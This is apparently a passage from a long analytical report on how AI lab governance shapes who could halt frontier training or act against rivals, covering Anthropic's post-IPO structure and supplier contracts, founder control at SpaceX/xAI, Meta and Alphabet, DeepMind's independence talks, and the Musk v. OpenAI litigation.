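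The listing also gave Anthropic enough money to meet its contractual commitments through a launch delay of a few months, though not necessarily through a permanent halt. Sharma suggests that boards test whether they could afford to postpone a launch for 90 days. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's commitments for the year after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, or an average of about $17 billion per 90 days. It puts net proceeds from the public and private share sales at about $117 billion.

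The argument against the arrangement is that it protects the founders' mistakes as well as their principles. Reuters draws a comparison with Meta, which resisted shareholder activists for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic spreads the power among seven people instead of giving it to one. But the seven may not be much of a check on one another, because they left OpenAI together, have worked closely since and have agreed on most big decisions for years. Two of them are siblings, who need only two more votes for a majority.

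The founders also have money at stake. Each has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charitable causes, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the offer price. A halt that halved the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion personally and reduce their planned gift by $8 billion. A founder who expects the gift to do a great deal of good could find its reduction harder to accept than the personal loss.

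Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Relying on the founders is the same kind of gamble. Tallarita, who discussed Anthropic's structure with Frazier in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), argued after OpenAI's crisis that a company serious about a social purpose must restrain both investors and executives. By that standard, the Class F share restrains investors very well. Restraining executives is left mainly to the Trust, and the override weakens the Trust in exactly the disputes where staff support the executives.

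The founders do not appear to want this freedom so they can halt development alone. By Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus accepts outside evaluators inside the company but makes other steps to slow development depend on what the rest of the industry does. He also notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its AI research. If the founders came to believe that winning was the safest course, public stockholders would be no better able to stop them from cutting off a rival than from helping one.

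## Amazon, Google and other suppliers that own shares in Anthropic

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but they cannot vote for its directors. They also rent it servers and chips, sell its models to their own cloud customers, and have promised it more money if it meets certain conditions. Both build competing models, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova. Any influence they have over Anthropic's board comes mostly from what the company owes them and still needs from them.

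### Stakes and votes after the listing

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% at the listing, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. The underwriters' extra shares then diluted them to roughly 14.5% and 13.3%.

Google bought part of its stake in a $26 billion private sale alongside the offering. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists the other buyers as Nvidia ($10 billion), AMD ($2.5 billion), Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft ($1 billion each) and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC ($500 million).

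All of these companies hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which have no general vote. The main exception is that Section 242 of the Delaware statute guarantees a class a separate vote on charter amendments that harm its own rights, even if the charter says the class has no votes. Amazon and Google could therefore vote against an amendment that cut the dividends on Class N shares alone.

The Delaware Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in January 2024. Fox and Snap had amended their charters to protect officers from some lawsuits without a vote by the holders of their non-voting shares. The court allowed this because the right to sue was not a special right of that class. Class N holders would also ordinarily have no vote on a merger, though in some mergers they could ask a court to set a fair cash price for their shares.

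Shareholders without voting rights can still sue over the directors' balancing duty if they own enough shares, and Amazon and Google own far more than the minimum. Enforcing the Trust's agreement instead requires 10% of voting power, and Class N shares appear to provide none.

Because these shareholders have no vote, Anthropic also has to disclose less about its deals with them. The parts of a prospectus that cover deals with large stockholders apply only to holders of voting stock. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's biggest commercial relationships therefore fall outside those parts.

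### Why Amazon owns more than its 12% limit

Amazon's contracts limit its ownership of Anthropic to 12%, which seems inconsistent with a stake of 14.6%. The limit matters mainly for Amazon's convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Their $6.2 billion of principal converts into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each, but only as far as the limit allows. At the listing, notes for 293 million shares converted. The rest became "rollover notes", which can convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the limit.

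The two percentages also seem to use different share counts. Amazon's preferred stock alone became about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of the 13.2 billion outstanding. On that count no notes could have converted, yet some did. The 1.94 billion shares Amazon ended up with are 12% of about 16.1 billion, so the contract's share count probably also includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not issued, such as those behind employees' options. Cape Fear Advisors puts the total with all such shares at 18.1 billion, or about 16.6 billion without Amazon's rollover notes, which is fairly close to the 16.1 billion.

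Amazon could have waived the limit but chose not to. If every note were converted, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic but still have no general vote. Google has a similar limit of 14.99%, which it can also waive. If Google's purchase at the listing had taken it over that limit, the excess would have become a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

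### The investors' rights agreement and the preferred director

Anthropic published its investors' rights agreement with its October filing. Such agreements commonly give investors rights to information, to buy into later rounds, and to have the company register their shares for public sale (registration rights), according to NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2024). These rights do not let an investor stop a training run.

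The model form also has an optional list of acts that need the approval of a director chosen by the preferred stockholders. The list includes leaving a line of business and licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. A company that agreed to both restrictions could not halt its research and give its models to a rival without that director's approval. In the model form, these restrictions end when the company goes public.

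Anthropic's preferred director had a weaker version of this veto before the listing, because 61% of the board could approve a matter on the veto list without her. That took four directors on a board of five, so she needed one ally to block a matter, and she would have needed two on a board of seven. The list is unpublished, and it isn't known whether it included a halt.

Amazon and Google could not vote for the preferred stockholders' director because their preferred stock was non-voting, so other investors elected the director. The preferred stockholders have had no director of their own since the listing.

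### Money that depends on growth

Several backers have promised Anthropic money that it can draw only if it keeps growing or keeps installing their chips. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms for Google and Amazon. The amounts below account for what Google and AMD paid in at the listing.

| Backer | Still available | What releases the money |
|---|---|---|
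| Google | Up to $10 billion, until December 2030 | Revenue targets for the previous twelve months, and conditions in computing contracts with third parties |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes | Rent falling due on Broadcom's equipment |

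Google can defer the part of its funding that is tied to revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. AMD's commitment also depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Broadcom, by contrast, finances Anthropic without giving it cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, and Anthropic can cover the quarterly rent by issuing Broadcom a note. Rijo reports that a note carries 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so after three years $10 billion of notes would have grown to about $13.1 billion at 9% or $14.7 billion at 13%.

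Broadcom, which owns stock in Anthropic, leases it AI chips and may also lend it up to $42 billion through notes. The notes could cover about a third of the rent under the 2026 lease, which comes to about $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

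The size of each commitment and Broadcom's interest rates are public, but Anthropic redacted many other terms, including Google's revenue targets, the units of capacity that release Amazon's money, the price of each pod of chips and several conversion prices. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far revenue would have to fall before Google could hold back its money. The main cloud contracts and AMD's supply agreement are not among the exhibits that Rijo lists, so the public has only Anthropic's summary of them.

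### What the competition authorities found

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, have read contracts that the public has not seen. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

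The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights to varying degrees across the partnerships. Consultation rights require the AI company to consult its backer before making certain decisions. Control rights give the backer some say over the outcome, and exclusivity rights restrict the AI company's dealings with the backer's competitors. The AI companies had also agreed to spend much of the investment on their backers' cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder to change suppliers, and that backers could learn sensitive technical and business information.

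The report is good evidence that a cloud company can have influence without voting shares. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic today, because the public version leaves out confidential details and Anthropic signed its largest contracts with Google and Amazon in 2026. The staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined both investments in 2024 and cleared them on different grounds. In September it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership under merger law, because Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. Amazon's level of influence did not affect that decision. In November the authority found that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law covers.

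The finding on Google is more informative, but it concerned a much smaller relationship. A new review would probably overturn the finding on Amazon, because Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 1% of that would be well over £70 million.

Non-voting shares also make US agencies less likely to review a deal before it closes, because the rules requiring advance notice of large deals mainly cover voting shares. The agencies can still challenge a purchase afterwards. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry as its chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

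A conflict of interest is a reason to watch the backers, but it does not show that they have acted on it. Zinner likewise says that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. There is no public record of Amazon, Google or Broadcom threatening to withhold money or servers to change a decision by Anthropic's board.

### What Anthropic would owe if it stopped training

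Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. About $214 billion of this is conditional or can be cancelled, for example if a supplier cannot finance its data centre. That leaves roughly $682 billion.

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to three cloud companies. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the servers. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

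If Anthropic halted training and had spent only $80 billion with Google by July 2033, it would owe the remaining $41.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It would owe the same amount even if the board had halted training because it decided that continuing was too dangerous.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing brought in about $117 billion, for a total of roughly $249 billion. If its revenue then fell to half of the third-quarter rate, or about $34 billion a year, it would be about $37 billion short of the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027. Salaries and other costs would widen the gap, but the reserve could still cover the first year's shortfall several times over.

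The later years would be much harder. The reserve is only 37% of the $682 billion, and revenue would probably keep falling as competitors released better models. Anthropic could save some money by cancelling its agreements with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Those agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Anthropic might also persuade other suppliers to take back servers they could rent to someone else, which seems plausible while computing power is scarce.

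A halt could also close off new funding:

- Google's $10 billion is the most exposed, because it depends on revenue. The targets cover the previous twelve months, so Anthropic might still meet them for a few quarters after sales began to fall, but Google's right to defer makes this unreliable.
- Amazon's $15 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion depend on new computing capacity. Anthropic could still receive this money if it kept installing chips to serve existing customers, but not if it stopped expanding.
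- Broadcom's notes might remain available, since their purpose is to cover rent. They could then help a board that had halted, by postponing cash payments at the cost of a growing debt. If the halt led to a breach, any new notes would carry the higher rate.

The first three total $27.5 billion, about 11% of the reserve, so losing them would not force a board to restart training. The existing bills constrain it much more.

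If Anthropic could not pay its suppliers, they could gain a vote on how it was reorganised in bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets a company abandon contracts it cannot afford, but the suppliers can then claim damages. Creditors who stand to lose money vote on the reorganisation plan, and Google, Amazon and Broadcom would probably be among the largest. They might prefer a plan that restarted training or sold the models to the highest bidder. A board that wanted a permanent halt would need to renegotiate its contracts long before bankruptcy.

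### How the backers' interests would divide

If a halt cut the $83 share price in half, Google's shares would lose about $74 billion in value. Amazon would lose about $80 billion on its shares and up to $64 billion on its rollover notes. Both would have good reason to object, but neither could vote the directors out.

Google's position is less clear than Amazon's. A halt at Anthropic would remove one of Gemini's strongest competitors, and Google might be the safer rival that Anthropic's board wanted to help. In that case Google would lose as a stockholder but gain as a competitor, and it would still collect at least the minimum payments for its servers. Directors who helped Google would need to show that Google had not used its position as supplier and lender to get that help, and an agreement between the two companies would draw close antitrust scrutiny.

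In a merger, the holders of Class N shares would have less influence than the founders, who control the general vote. But a competitor that absorbed Anthropic would take on its minimum payments, and a cloud company might not want to promise tens of billions of dollars to its own competitors. If Anthropic bought a rival for cash, it would have less money for its own bills.

Amazon and Google have the most leverage over a decision by Anthropic to cut off rivals, because they are rivals. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces provided 44% of Anthropic's revenue, or nearly $15 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The marketplaces bill these customers and pass the money on to Anthropic after deducting their fees, EconoTimes reports. If Anthropic refused to supply one of these companies, it would endanger a large part of its sales and its relationship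 with a cloud provider it could not easily leave.

Smaller rivals have no such protection. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it contracts directly with customers who buy through the marketplaces. Anthropic can therefore probably refuse a competitor there as well as on its own website. Amazon and Google would have little reason to object if the company refused was also their competitor.

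Amazon also has a smaller source of financial leverage. When its remaining notes fall due, it can choose to recover the principal, about $5.2 billion, by reducing payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. The notes are worth far more as shares, so Amazon would normally prefer to convert them. It would want the principal back only if Anthropic's share price had collapsed, which is when Anthropic would most need the payments.

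Like Microsoft with OpenAI, the cloud companies could probably suspend accounts that Anthropic used for an unlawful attack on a rival. But Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool spread across several suppliers and four families of chips. One supplier might see only part of the activity, and cutting off Anthropic's access to its servers might not end the attack.

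## Labs controlled by a founder or a parent company: xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

Elon Musk can replace the whole board of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg can do the same at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can do so together at Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind. None of these companies has a body like Anthropic's Trust or the OpenAI Foundation, with a public mission and the power to remove directors. xAI was a public benefit corporation for about a year, and DeepMind's founders spent years trying to limit Google's control of their work.

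### xAI's year as a public benefit corporation

xAI was formed in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), an extract from the state's business register. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that the company promised a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That purpose mentions neither AI nor safety, so directors could have used it to justify almost any decision. Nevada required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report.

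xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change went unnoticed until a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the records. A summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in court papers in May 2025.

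Losing benefit corporation status changed what xAI's directors had to consider, but not who could replace them, because no outside body had ever held that power.

xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both as deals between companies under common control. Musk was on both sides each time. SpaceX had moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, according to Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk's control and curbs shareholder rights*, so Texas law now governs the board above xAI.

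### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, after US regulators declared its registration effective on June 11 (SpaceX, 2026). The public's Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. In *S-1/A#2*, an amended draft of its prospectus, SpaceX expected Musk to have 84.4% of the votes after the offering, counting options he could soon exercise. Fortune (2026) put his share at 82.4%, excluding the options.

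Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight or nine. Musk has 93.6% of the Class B shares, and his overall majority lets him choose the other directors too. He can elect them all by signing a written consent, without calling a meeting or giving notice.

SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. Under the company's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Pension funds objected to the plan in a letter, pointing out that he could lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026). In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common", because boards can usually remove a chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

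The charter also leaves Musk free to own a business that competes with SpaceX. If SpaceX stopped its AI research, he could do the same work at another of his companies.

### Limits on stockholder suits in Texas

Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation need no minimum stake to bring a derivative suit. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require a stake of up to 3% of the shares, and SpaceX chose the maximum, which was worth about $53 billion at the offer price of $135. Among SpaceX's directors and top executives, only Musk and Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm's funds hold about 3.8%, could meet the threshold alone. Other holders could combine their shares, but they would need a very large group. SpaceX reports that a federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company.

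A group that reached 3% would still find it hard to win. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law. The plaintiffs must rebut at least one of these presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Nevada law protects directors in much the same way.

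If Musk had SpaceX license its best model cheaply to another company he controls, a judge in Delaware might ask whether the deal was fair. In Texas, a director's personal interest in a deal is not enough for liability, so plaintiffs would have to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing.

SpaceX's bylaws also control where its shareholders can sue:

1. Nearly all disputes go first to the Texas Business Court.
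2. If another court refuses, in a final judgment, to send a case there, it goes to private arbitration in Houston.
3. If a court finds that it cannot enforce the arbitration clause, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the state courts of Harris County hear it.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) calls this the first major use of a new federal policy on shareholder arbitration. Under the bylaws, arbitration is the fallback for investors' claims, although Particle News calls it the only path.

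SpaceX shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions. Someone who lost $2,000 because of a misleading prospectus could not share the cost of a lawsuit with thousands of others, and the company acknowledges that suing might cost some investors more than they could recover. It applies the same rules to federal securities claims but concedes that its legal position is untested. Suing is much more practical for buyers of Anthropic's shares.

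To put a proposal to a vote, a SpaceX shareholder must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes, which is impossible without soliciting Musk. The shareholder must own a minimum stake, which the filing gives as 3% of the voting shares in one part and $1 million of stock in another.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wrote to SpaceX days before the listing that public buyers would have little or no voice. The restrictions on shareholders' claims do not bind prosecutors, antitrust agencies or rivals that own no SpaceX stock. They might bind a rival that does own stock, because the bylaws cover shareholders' claims under "trade regulation laws", and SpaceX could argue that this includes antitrust.

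### The four test decisions at SpaceX

Musk could order a halt and help a rival on his own authority as chief executive. If the directors objected, he could replace them the same day. They could vote for a halt he opposed, but it would last only until he signed the consent removing them. Nobody else can reverse his decision, and a stockholder suit would almost certainly fail unless he had broken the law or acted dishonestly.

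He has enough votes to approve a merger alone, and Class B holders have a separate vote on some mergers, so he can also block one. Antitrust agencies are the main outside check.

Cutting off a rival would be even easier. From early 2027, for example, SpaceX could use its right to end Anthropic's computing agreements without permission from a court or regulator, though it would lose a very large customer.

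Like any other executive, Musk has no legal authority to disrupt a rival unlawfully. Texas's protections do not cover crimes committed knowingly, though the 3% threshold still applies to derivative suits over them. An employee could refuse an illegal order from Musk, but no director could dismiss him.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Zuckerberg had 60.8% of Meta's votes on April 1, 2026, according to the company's proxy statement (Meta, 2026). He owns 99.8% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), an investor campaigning against the arrangement, puts his economic stake at 14%. He could sell about 110 million of his 342 million shares and still hold a majority of the votes.

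NorthStar urged Meta stockholders to support one vote per share, arguing that Zuckerberg's control had shielded management from accountability. The resolution, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, suggested phasing out the extra votes within seven years. A separate proposal asked Meta to publish voting results by share class. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, published the supporting argument that ownership figures alone cannot show how each class voted.

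Both proposals failed on May 27, 2026. The totals below come from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The last column is an estimate that assumes Zuckerberg voted all his shares against each proposal, as the board recommended.

| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Support among other votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 1.313 billion | 3.648 billion | 85% |
| Publish results by share class | 0.999 billion | 3.964 billion | 65% |
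| Report on the use of data in AI | 0.504 billion | 4.447 billion | 33% |
| Assess data-protection risks of AI chatbots | 0.328 billion | 4.629 billion | 21% |

Zuckerberg's votes also, in effect, decided at least one board seat. John Elkann, an Italian industrialist, was elected even though about 55% of the other votes were withheld from him, assuming Zuckerberg supported all twelve nominees.

The two AI proposals did badly even with Zuckerberg's votes excluded. Outside stockholders clearly want more power over Meta, but they have shown little sign of wanting to use it to restrain the company's AI work. Both proposals were only requests for reports, so the results are weak evidence of how investors would vote on a halt.

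Zuckerberg is in nearly the same position as Musk on the four test decisions. He can order a halt, and he can use his votes to approve or defeat a merger. Meta's directors may be able to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could vote them out by the next annual meeting. He would find it harder to cut competitors off, because Meta has already published the weights of several models and cannot recall the copies.

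Meta's stockholders can sue more easily than SpaceX's, because Meta is a Delaware corporation and even a small holder can bring a derivative suit. Meta is not a public benefit corporation, so directors who helped a rival might have to argue that a disaster caused by AI would damage Meta's advertising business. A judge would probably accept that argument if the directors honestly believed it.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

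DeepMind's founders wanted protection from Google before selling it the company in 2014. According to 9to5Google, citing a report in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement would reportedly give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

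On paper, this would be a stronger power than Anthropic's Trust has, because the ethics board would have controlled the technology directly.

There are good reasons to doubt 9to5Google's view that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Nobody has published the text. Google also owned DeepMind after the sale, so it could probably have had its subsidiary waive the agreement unless the founders or another outsider could enforce it. Somebody would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI, a question that troubled Microsoft and OpenAI too.

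The founders later asked for a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists a partial spinout and the kind of structure that nonprofit groups use among their options. According to TechYes's account of the same report, the founders reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. They would have had much less reason to spend years negotiating if the earlier agreement had already guaranteed this.

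Google ended the talks in April 2021. Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks* reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, had a seat on the board but had moved to Google by then. Executives who answer to Google's management can advise it usefully but are badly placed to overrule it.

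DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because Google owned the company and paid for its research. They could threaten to resign, but they could not take DeepMind with them. They would have had more power before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement.

### Who decides at Alphabet

Google DeepMind now answers to Alphabet's management, which answers to the company's ten-member board. The board includes Page, Brin and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but not Hassabis.

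According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3% in April 2026. Their combined 52.7% lets them elect every director when they agree. If they disagree and every share is voted, Page needs about 48% of the remaining votes to win and Brin needs about 52%. Outside stockholders therefore have influence at Alphabet that they lack at Meta, but only when Page and Brin disagree.

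Investors have tried to change this too. In June 2026, a resolution for one vote per share, set out in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, won about 31% of the vote. Page and Brin hold more than half the votes, so most of the other votes cast must have been in favour.

Pichai could probably order Google DeepMind to stop training a model, and Alphabet's board could overrule him. Under Delaware's default rules, four of the ten directors could be enough to halt the work and help a rival, because six make a quorum and four are a majority of six. Page and Brin could replace the board to reverse its decision or to order a halt it had refused, but only if they acted together.

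The board could also buy a rival for cash, subject to antitrust review. Managers could cut off a competitor's access to models or chips, though doing this to Anthropic would hurt Google financially because Google owns a stake in it. As at the other companies, directors and founders cannot authorise a crime, even if they all agree.

### Whether one controller makes drastic action easier

A founder with a majority can act much faster than a divided board like OpenAI's in 2023. Musk and Zuckerberg don't need to build a coalition or worry that directors will change sides, and no investor can remove them for a decision that lowers the share price.

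But this makes drastic action easier only if the controller wants it. Anthropic's trustees could try to bring about a halt by electing directors who favour one, even if the founders objected. Worried directors at Meta or SpaceX have no similar option, because the controller can replace them.

A halt that depends on one person is also easy to end. A competitor that slowed down because Musk promised to stop would have to trust him not to change his mind, and nobody within SpaceX could hold him to his promise. A binding contract would help, but would carry an antitrust risk.

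Controllers also have a lot of money at stake. Musk's SpaceX shares, excluding options and restricted stock he has yet to earn, were worth about $643 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost him about $64 billion. That might not deter him, since he would still be extremely rich and could not lose his job over it. The more serious constraint on controllers is that researchers can leave any of these companies, whoever has the votes.

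### Whether a diversified company has more to lose

A company with several large businesses can afford to stop training frontier models more easily than one that sells little except AI. Meta made a profit of $60 billion on revenue of $201 billion in 2025, and its advertising business would survive a halt, though it might weaken. Anthropic would have to keep paying for servers while its revenue fell. The claim that diversified companies have more to lose from a halt is therefore mostly wrong.

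The argument is much more convincing for unlawful disruption. SpaceX has major contracts with NASA and the US Department of Defense, and the government can bar a company that commits serious crimes from receiving new contracts. An attack on a rival AI lab could therefore endanger SpaceX's rocket business. Alphabet and Meta would also risk businesses far larger than their AI labs.

More people can sue at Meta and Alphabet than at unlisted companies, but SpaceX's 3% rule and ban on class actions remove most of this difference in its case. Even where suits are easy to bring, they threaten a board that helps a competitor more than one that drives a competitor out of the market.

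## Court tests of mission guardians: Musk v. OpenAI and Ben and Jerry's v. Unilever

Stockholders usually sue a board to protect their money. Lawsuits to enforce a company's mission are much rarer, and two of them show how hard such cases are to win. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, sued its parent company, Unilever, for interfering with its social mission. Each case took about 21 months to reach the ruling that ended most of it, and neither ruling decided whether anyone had betrayed the mission.

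Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for people who can override investors to protect a company's mission. Gioino reports that only three for-profit companies have ever had them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why attorneys general enforce charitable purposes

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue its trustees, but a charity's beneficiaries are the public, or a large part of it. If all of them could sue, a charity might spend its donations on lawyers, but someone must be able to sue or its directors could ignore its purpose. American law traditionally gives that power to one public official, the state's attorney general.

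Attorneys general have many charities to watch and may be reluctant to take on a powerful one. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) that a charity's own trustees could also sue, supplementing the attorney general's work. Trustees are few and already responsible for the charity, so letting them sue would not expose it to harassment by the general public.

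Musk was no longer a director of OpenAI when he sued, so he had to rely mainly on his rights as a donor. He also asked California's attorney general to let him sue on the state's behalf, but had received no answer by March 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated their own terms with OpenAI instead.

### The early injunction

Musk filed his federal suit on August 5, 2024. That November, he and two other plaintiffs, xAI and the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order restraining a defendant until trial. They had to show that they would probably win and that waiting would cause harm that a later ruling could not repair. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also had to consider fairness to both sides and the public interest.

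She refused all four requests in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

| What the plaintiffs wanted to stop | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft discouraging investors from funding rivals | Weak evidence, mainly three news articles |
| Microsoft and OpenAI sharing board members or observers | No standing, because the two people involved had already left |
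| OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company | Musk had not shown that he would probably win |
| OpenAI doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest | No standing under California's law on self-dealing |

Musk's request to block the conversion came closest to succeeding. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit would cause irreparable harm. She wrote that if Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, fairness and the public interest would favour an injunction. But Musk had no gift agreement, only emails about OpenAI's aims, and she called his chance of success "a toss-up". His February 2025 offer to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion did not help his case, because he was asking her to forbid their transfer to anyone else.

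Gonzalez Rogers offered a trial on the conversion that autumn and warned that the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial began in late April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its reorganisation.

### A donor's right to sue

Before the trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the standing argument in January 2026 (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

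An older edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, said that creating a charitable trust did not by itself give a person the right to sue to enforce it, but the current edition says that it does. Gonzalez Rogers found that California courts follow the newer edition and had already let a donor sue the fundraising foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship that the university had failed to fill properly.

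OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given most of his roughly $38 million through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own the money donors put into them. Gonzalez Rogers held that this did not end his right to sue, because he had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She applied California law because the nonprofit's assets and main activities were in California, even though it was a Delaware corporation.

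A donor's right to sue is still narrow. A donor may create a trust by giving money for a specific purpose, but not by giving it for a charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source, and Gonzalez Rogers left it to the trial to determine whether he had. The ruling comes from one trial judge, and it does not help people who bought shares in an AI company, because a share purchase is not a charitable gift.

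### The trial and the verdict

Four claims against OpenAI survived, but Musk dropped the two for fraud on April 24, 2026, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI breach the trust.

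According to Fortune (2026), Musk asked the court to restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. He also sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages.

On May 18, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

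Each cut-off was counted back from the date Musk filed the claim. A claim was too late if he had known, or should have known, about the alleged wrong before its cut-off. He had three years to sue over a charitable trust, so that cut-off was August 5, 2021, and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so that one was August 5, 2022. The American Bazaar gives a third date, November 14, 2021, which is three years before Musk added Microsoft to the suit.

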